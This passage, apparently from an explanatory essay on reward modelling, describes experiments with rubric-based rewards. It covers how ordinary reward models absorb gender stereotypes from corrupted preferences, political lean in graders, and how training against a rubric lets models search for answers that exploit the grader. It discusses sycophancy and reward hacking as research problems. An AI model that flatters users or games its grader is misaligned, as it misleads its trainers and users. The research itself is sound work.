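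They also fitted a version in which items describing bad behaviour could never have a positive weight, and it gave similar results. This rule helps guard against learning to reward sycophancy, but it determines only the sign of each weight, not its size. It also can't help with items that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as arguing for a conservative position. The researchers left the two political items unconstrained in that version.

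In a second experiment, closer to the problem of biased votes, the researchers corrupted preferences between job recommendations so that a growing share followed gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes, and so did the language models trained with those rewards, even when recommending films instead of jobs. Rubric-based rewards changed little. Their rubric had an item for whether an answer treated men and women differently, but none for which sex it favoured, so the reward could not directly express the stereotype.

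Political opinion will be harder to keep out of the labels. A rubric for forum replies would need items for accuracy and reasoning, and a language model would have to grade replies on them. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left even though they were trained only to prefer true statements, and a grader with a similar lean could give left-leaning replies higher accuracy scores. Scott and Roberts removed the subreddit's name from the reward model's input, but political opinion could still affect the score because it remains in the text.

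Gaebler and colleagues also chose from a fixed set of answers, so their models could not search for answers that exploit the grader. Training directly against a rubric, or against Shapira and colleagues' penalty for sycophancy, would make that search possible.
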